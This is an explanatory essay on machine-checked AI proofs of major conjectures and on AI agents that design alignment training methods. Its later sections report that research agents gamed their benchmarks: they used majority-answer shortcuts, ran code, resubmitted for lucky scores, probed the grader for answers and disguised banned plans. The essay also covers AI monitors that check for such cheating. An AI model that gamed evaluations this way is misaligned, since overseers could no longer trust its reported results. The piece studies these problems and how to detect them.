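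Both companies published Lean proofs. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly slower running time than its paper does. The slower time still disproves the hypothesis. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, which Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes as a weakness. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. For someone who only wants to know whether the hypothesis is false, reading the formal statement matters more than comparing it with the paper, because the checked theorem stands even if the paper contains a mistake.

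The two Lean proofs also counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers described something closer to an ordinary computer. By 6 November an independent programmer, Carlos Toledo, had reported computer checks connecting the two kinds of machine, though a few steps of the argument were still in prose. Toledo concedes in the notes that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one is still a matter of interpretation and has not been proved.

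People began to understand the result quickly. OpenAI's first write-up was "completely unreadable", according to a report in *Science* that Novaknown quotes, and a team spent ten days rewriting it before the announcement. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof that made the argument clearer but the algorithm somewhat slower. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary refutation, which *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites. Siggy outlined the argument that month in a personal blog post, *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). OpenAI had asked Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead a review, but they had not issued a report by then.

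Theorists also needed a replacement for the refuted hypothesis, because hundreds of published results relied on it to show that a problem was hard. Within weeks, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that a weaker assumption from 1990 can support slightly weaker versions of such results. That assumption rules out only algorithms much faster than the new ones.

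### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September 2026, has a machine-checked proof and a written one, which may be different proofs. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, and formalized the full result in Lean.

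In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean proof with the written one and concluded that they do not correspond. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds when the kernel accepts the result. If a step of the original is vague or wrong, the AI can substitute another step that works. The theorem is then proved, but the check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

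Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always resolve the ambiguities in written mathematics correctly. This result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that translations usually fail, and a mathematician can still compare one particular proof with its translation. But their example matters for anyone trying to learn from an AI's paper, because a reader who relies on the Lean check may spend weeks studying an argument that the kernel never tested.

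### From three weeks to several years

The Unique Games Conjecture took longer to understand than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns systems of equations in which each equation gives the difference between two unknowns modulo p, as if counting hours on a clock with p hours. Suppose some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations. The conjecture says that finding a choice that satisfies even 1 per cent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the conjecture is true, the best known approximate methods for many practical problems cannot be improved much.

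OpenAI released a proof with a Lean version on 6 October. Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist at the University of Texas who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, began reading it that night. According to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), her first reaction was that it felt "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The paper cited irrelevant work and scattered its main claims, and she found it impossible to read without an AI's help.

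About three weeks later, Moshkovitz gave two talks explaining the proof to colleagues in Berkeley. She had studied it almost full-time with several other experts, including Subhash Khot, who proposed the conjecture, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. She identified the main new idea as a way of encoding information, which she calls "Hadamard with a noise test", and found some smaller tricks that could be useful elsewhere. No human understood the proof when it was released. Experts were able to explain it before the end of the month, but they were among the best-qualified people in the world to do so.

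The Riemann hypothesis will probably take far longer. The hypothesis, stated in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. It has no accompanying paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day.

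*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The library already contained a statement of the hypothesis, an advantage that those checking many AI proofs lack. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Alpöge had announced a proof of a broader conjecture, the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but the certificate covers only the original hypothesis.

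Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people, with help from AI models, had reported problems in it. Experts could read Masullo's argument, and one had been doing so for months, but that did not make it correct. Mathematicians had excellent grounds to believe Alpöge's proof within a day, even though nobody could read it from end to end.

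Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas from the Riemann proof will take years. The proof draws on a large part of modern number theory, so even specialists will find much of it unfamiliar. But Alpöge guided Claude through months of work and so already knows something about how the proof came together. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

### Does a theorem count as progress before anyone understands it?

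Heidari and Mohseni call a theorem that a computer has checked but nobody understands "potential progress". They follow the philosophical view that science advances when people can explain more of the world. On this view, a mathematician who learns from the proof checker Lean that a theorem is true is much like someone who hears it from a reliable witness. Understanding the theorem would include being able to apply its main ideas to new problems without the machine. The paper contrasts this with the rival view that progress means accumulating knowledge, so every correct new result counts as progress.

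The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that a verdict from Lean can be valuable on its own. Once researchers knew the hypothesis was false, they knew to stop building on it, and they could have started looking for a replacement without reading the proof. *Lowered crossover points* notes that the verdict also refutes a related conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, through a known link between the two problems. Researchers needed the argument itself to do more, such as adapting the method to count how many settings satisfy each possible number of conditions, which the same paper does.

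Aaronson wants to keep human understanding central but rejects the view that companies should leave open problems alone. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replies that anyone may try to solve a mathematical problem, and that protecting mathematicians' enjoyment or careers is not an argument about the public interest. He expects practical uses to follow once people, or AI models, have understood the new ideas. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release were more guarded, calling it the beginning of the process of human understanding and warning that mathematics cannot consist only of interpreting what AI companies produce.

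Companies can make that process easier or harder. OpenAI posted hundreds of results at once, which left mathematicians racing one another through unclear papers for little credit. When an Anthropic model found faster algorithms for two well-known problems, the company paid two experts, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, to work through the idea and publish a readable version. The drawback, Aaronson notes, is that a private company then chooses who gets to explain its discoveries.

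The disagreement is partly about which word to use, since both sides agree that the theorems are true and worth explaining. It matters in practice for results that few people care about. Experts were waiting for a result on the Unique Games Conjecture, but a theorem in a small field may have only three people able to explain it, all busy with other results from the same release. If understanding is part of the goal, such theorems need the funding that Heidari and Mohseni call for, and counting theorems will overstate how much mathematics has gained.

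### Software, circuits and drugs

People can use a proof checker outside mathematics wherever they can write down exactly what they require. Testing every combination of inputs to an 80-input circuit would take billions of years, but a proof can cover them all. Programmers can prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Writing the requirement and the proof can be laborious, even when people find the point obvious. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow returns to a short proof he had explained the year before. The proof relies on a certain simple calculation running quickly, which had seemed too obvious to mention but is very complicated to formalise. AI is reducing this work. Fortnow was drafting the post to explain why a recent OpenAI result lacked a Lean proof when OpenAI published one.

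The proof covers a description of the program or circuit, so it applies to the real thing only if the two match. Trail of Bits found a mismatch of this kind, in which the compiled function did something its definition did not allow. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit would be even harder to verify this way, because a proof about its logic gates would have left out the unidentified physical effect that made it work.

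Many requirements can't be stated exactly. ECMWF could prove that its weather network never predicts negative rain, because that depends only on the network's arithmetic, but proving that tomorrow's forecast is right would require an exact description of the atmosphere. Proofs about a drug's effects face the same problem, because nobody can completely describe the human body, let alone every patient who might take the drug. An engineer could prove that a pump's software never orders more than 20 units of a medicine, but only tests on patients can show whether 20 units is safe.

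## AI-designed training methods: an experiment in alignment research

A computer can check a proof completely because mathematicians agree on exactly what a proof is, but nobody has an exact description of a safe AI. Researchers therefore judge a new training method by the trained model's test scores. In April 2026 researchers working with Anthropic reported that AI agents had designed training methods that scored far higher than methods two human researchers had tuned. People could follow how the agents' methods worked, but the researchers who reported the result did not expect that to last.

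### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. This will be harder if the systems' knowledge surpasses that of the people who train them, who will then sometimes label good answers as bad and bad answers as good. Researchers study this problem on a small scale, using a weak AI model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the advanced system. The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those labels. They hope the strong model will use its existing knowledge to avoid copying the mistakes.

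Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with about half a billion weights and a student with about 4 billion. In the main task, the models read two replies to a chat message and predicted which one people had preferred. The researchers scored each training method by its performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

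The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on the right answers. Suppose the teacher picks the right reply 60 per cent of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80 per cent. A method that brings the student to 65 per cent has a PGR of 5/20, or 0.25, and one that brings it to 79 per cent has a PGR of 19/20, or 0.95. A PGR of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that the student is right 95 per cent of the time. A negative PGR means that the student ended up less accurate than its teacher.

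### Nine agents and 800 hours

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research, and their best result was 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the same problem. Each copy had its own workspace, and all nine shared a forum and a code store. A separate scoring service held the right answers. The copies thought of methods, ran experiments, read one another's findings and tried again.

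Within five days they reached 0.97. They had worked for 800 hours between them, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting suggestion, such as changing how much each training example counts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas. These agents still scored almost three times as well as the two researchers. Giving the agents a fixed sequence of steps made their results worse.

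The contest between people and agents was uneven because the agents could invent methods, whereas the researchers tuned existing ones, and the agents had far more working hours. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The best score from hundreds of methods tried on the same test is usually partly due to luck, so 0.97 is probably a little too high.

### One of the best methods, step by step

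Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, without identifying the one that scored 0.97. The best of the five scored 0.93. It works like this:

1. The student reads each pair of replies in both orders. A small program searches the numbers inside the student for a pattern that sorts the pairs into two groups and reverses when the replies swap places. It needs no right answers to do this.
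2. The program can't tell which group means "the first reply is better", so it chooses the reading that agrees with the teacher more often.
3. It compares the pattern with the teacher's mark on every pair. Pairs on which they agree count heavily in training. Pairs on which they disagree count very little, since one of the two must be wrong.
4. After a short round of training, the program makes small random changes to some of the student's weights. It moves the weights in whichever direction makes the student's choices more confident and more consistent.
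5. The program repeats all this from 16 random starting points and averages the students' predictions, leaving out the most extreme.

"Consistent" has an exact meaning in the fourth step. Let p be the probability the student gives to the first reply being better, and q the probability it gives to the first reply being better after the two have swapped places. The method calculates

consistency = 1 − |p − (1 − q)|

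A student that prefers the same reply in both orders might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, which gives a consistency of 1. A student that favours whichever reply comes first might have p = 0.9 and q = 0.9, which gives a consistency of 0.2. The method can detect that the second student is not judging the replies without knowing which reply people preferred.

But consistency is a proxy for accuracy. A student that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent, could be very confident, and would often be wrong. The method works only if the student's consistent predictions also tend to be correct, which the researchers could confirm only by checking them against the right answers.

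### New tasks and a larger model

The researchers next applied the agents' two best methods to different tasks, adjusting the settings for each task but not the designs. The tasks were to decide whether answers to mathematics problems were correct and whether pieces of code were correct. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, and the coding score was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. These scores are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents had not developed the methods on those tasks.

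The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues explained that the method relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, and those guesses were much poorer for code than for mathematics. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the problem before the test.

In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had released to the public, the model's score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic calls the method used the agents' most effective one, but Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. Nobody has reported whether the highest-scoring method would have done better.

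The method they tried estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example, partly by using the untrained student's answers, and then corrects the teacher's marks. With Anthropic's data, the student's answers were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect the way they prompted for those answers was at fault, because the model had to choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. They also warn that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, much as Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit depended on one chip.

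This matters more for the training method than it did for the circuit, because Thompson could move his circuit to another chip and measure how well it worked. Calculating a PGR requires the right answers, and the method is meant for a future in which people can't supply them. A company that used the method to train a system more capable than its staff would be using it outside the tested range, on the task the company cared about most.

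### How the agents gamed the test

Some agents found ways to score well without learning anything from the weak teacher. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it had the student always choose that answer. On coding, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. They also sorted the solutions by which AI model had written them and learned which models made more mistakes.

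Other agents exploited the scoring. They trained the same method many times from different random starts, kept the luckiest result and built on it. They also changed predictions one at a time to see whether the score went up, which revealed some of the right answers.

The researchers wanted to know how well a student can learn from an unreliable teacher. Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works, but it counts as gaming here because the student then gets its answers from somewhere other than the teacher. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

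Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, about 10 in hundreds of hours of work. Testing on harder questions of the same kind did not expose the shortcuts, because the most common answer was often right on those too. The researchers used the chat task for the main search partly because it was harder to cheat on. They advise testing any method found this way on completely different data.

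Anthropic adds that people should inspect the methods as well as the scores, which depends on people being able to understand the methods. Anyone who reads "choose the most common answer" can see that this method doesn't use the teacher, but a shortcut hidden in a method that nobody could follow would look like a success.

### "Alien science"

Wen and colleagues use "alien science" to mean research that produces ideas people would not have thought of. Their example is a method that scored 0.75. It compares the student's internal representations of the training examples and checks, among other things, whether similar examples have the same mark from the teacher. It then trains on the half of the examples whose marks best fit these representations.

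The idea is unusual, but people can follow it. A mark is more likely to be a mistake if it disagrees with the marks on all the most similar examples. Wen and colleagues state that all the agents' ideas remained understandable, and that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. So none of these methods is an unexplained output, though someone who saw only the scores could not have known that.

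They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. The agents might then produce methods that score well but that nobody can verify, and science would become raising scores without understanding why they rise. The authors suggest training agents to make their work readable. Anthropic also worries that future methods could contain faults that are hard to notice.

### Ten alignment failures

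*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and each search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

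The researchers measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks and calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's score from 40 to 85 per cent closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75 per cent of the gap. They combined the benchmarks by multiplying the results together and taking a root, so an agent could not win by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the others. A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero.

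| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Pursues a high score instead of what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people from different groups | 60% |
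| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen. On all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were quite close to the originals, such as the one for power seeking, which used new games from the same collection. A tougher test was Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a situation, holds a conversation with the model under test and looks for bad behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost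 every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people had proposed one. Anthropic's example, deception, compares the best method from each of several agent runs, which closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, with the average human idea, which closed 20 per cent. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at only 20 per cent. The researchers also couldn't see results and improve their ideas, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and people.

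In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning attempt used only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The comparison also covers only the ten failures, while Anthropic's full training has to address many more.

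The researchers took more precautions than in April. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it should work. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. A further search of the agents' records, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these attempts, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the methods in the table came from a cheating attempt that the monitor caught.

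The short papers make "alien science" less likely, but an agent's explanation of why its method works is still only a hypothesis, because the method may raise a score for a different reason.

### Why reviewers might miss the errors that matter

Companies may eventually want AI agents to do most of the research that determines whether the next AI system is safe. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

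Their argument starts from the difference between research tasks with clear right answers, such as checking whether a program runs, and tasks that need judgement, such as deciding how much an honesty test on one model reveals about a more advanced one. Experts are often wrong on the hardest judgement tasks and cannot tell that they are. Human researchers face this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI research to make it worse.

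Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, 50 obvious and 50 subtle, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They find 50 mistakes and miss 50. If training then removes every obvious mistake, the number they find falls from 50 to 5, which looks like a tenfold improvement, but the number they miss falls only from 50 to 45.

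Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

The evidence may also be less varied than it looks. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to have the same blind spots. Suppose ten studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is 1 in 10 billion if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all rely on one assumption that has a 10 per cent chance of being false. A human reviewer may not notice the shared assumption, especially among hundreds of papers.

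Some arguments for the safety of a very advanced AI may use concepts that people can't understand at all. Reviewers would then have no way to find errors in those arguments.

Other sciences recover from mistakes like these by trying things out. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because they may discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous system. A badly misaligned AI might leave no opportunity to correct the error.

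They offer two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can mark and hope that good judgement carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break a hard question into parts that people can judge. Both have unsolved problems. The first requires someone to know whether the judgement carried over, and current versions of the second have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

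Most of this is reasoning about future systems, and nobody has measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to find out, such as having agents continue research projects whose results people already know. In the August study, 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, which gives some support to the concern about similar agents. But those agents had also read the same survey of earlier work and shared their results, so their common weights may not be the main reason they chose the same technique.

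### Does an objective benchmark solve the problem?

Chen and colleagues reply that their own work avoids the danger because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This is partly right. A persuasive explanation can't raise a method's benchmark score or make it pass hidden tests. But people still have to decide what to measure and how large a change to accept, and the study's results show how much depends on those decisions.

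The researchers rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, and Anthropic reports that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities". But Chen and colleagues report in their appendices that the models' ability to follow detailed instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each method still passed, because with only 200 test questions the check would usually miss a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but does not show that they are unchanged.

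Together, the ten results are stronger evidence of a loss than any one of them alone. If the methods had no effect on this ability, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in 1,000 times. The tests used the same questions and some used the same starting model, so the true odds are less extreme, but a real loss is still the most likely explanation. The threshold people chose hid this loss, even though the benchmark was objective.

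Two measures of the same failure can also disagree. In a side experiment, the researchers made agents look for more original methods. The agents' new method for reducing sycophancy did at least as well as the usual one on the benchmarks they were optimizing for, but worse in Petri's conversations. The benchmarks alone gave no reason to prefer the usual method.

Some of the judges are also not independent. AI models grade some of the benchmarks. In Petri, one Claude model both conducts the conversation and judges it. Claude Opus 4.8 designed most of the methods and also searched the records for cheating, so it might miss a kind of cheating that it does not recognise as cheating. The monitor's figure of 2.4 per cent is therefore a minimum. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future ones might.

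The main limitation is that the benchmarks are proxies, as extra heartbeats were for the makers of flecainide. They measure ten known failures in short tests on mostly small models. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and they accept that the results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They also note that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to improve.

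So the reply holds for the narrow question of whether a method makes a model deceive less often on tests of deception, which benchmarks can establish better than a reviewer's opinion could. Deciding whether a model that passes such tests is safe to release still takes judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks of that kind.

### Safe because it is not yet capable enough

Anthropic has to make that judgement about its own models. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October.

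Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

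Limited capability is a reasonable ground for confidence. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan unnoticed can't do much harm that way, even if nobody can explain what its training did to it. But this argument depends on evaluators measuring the model's abilities correctly, and Anthropic's report lists the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

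An argument that models are safe because they are weak becomes less convincing with each more capable model, whereas a training method that really made models safe might keep working as they improved. The report warns that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but this time METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.
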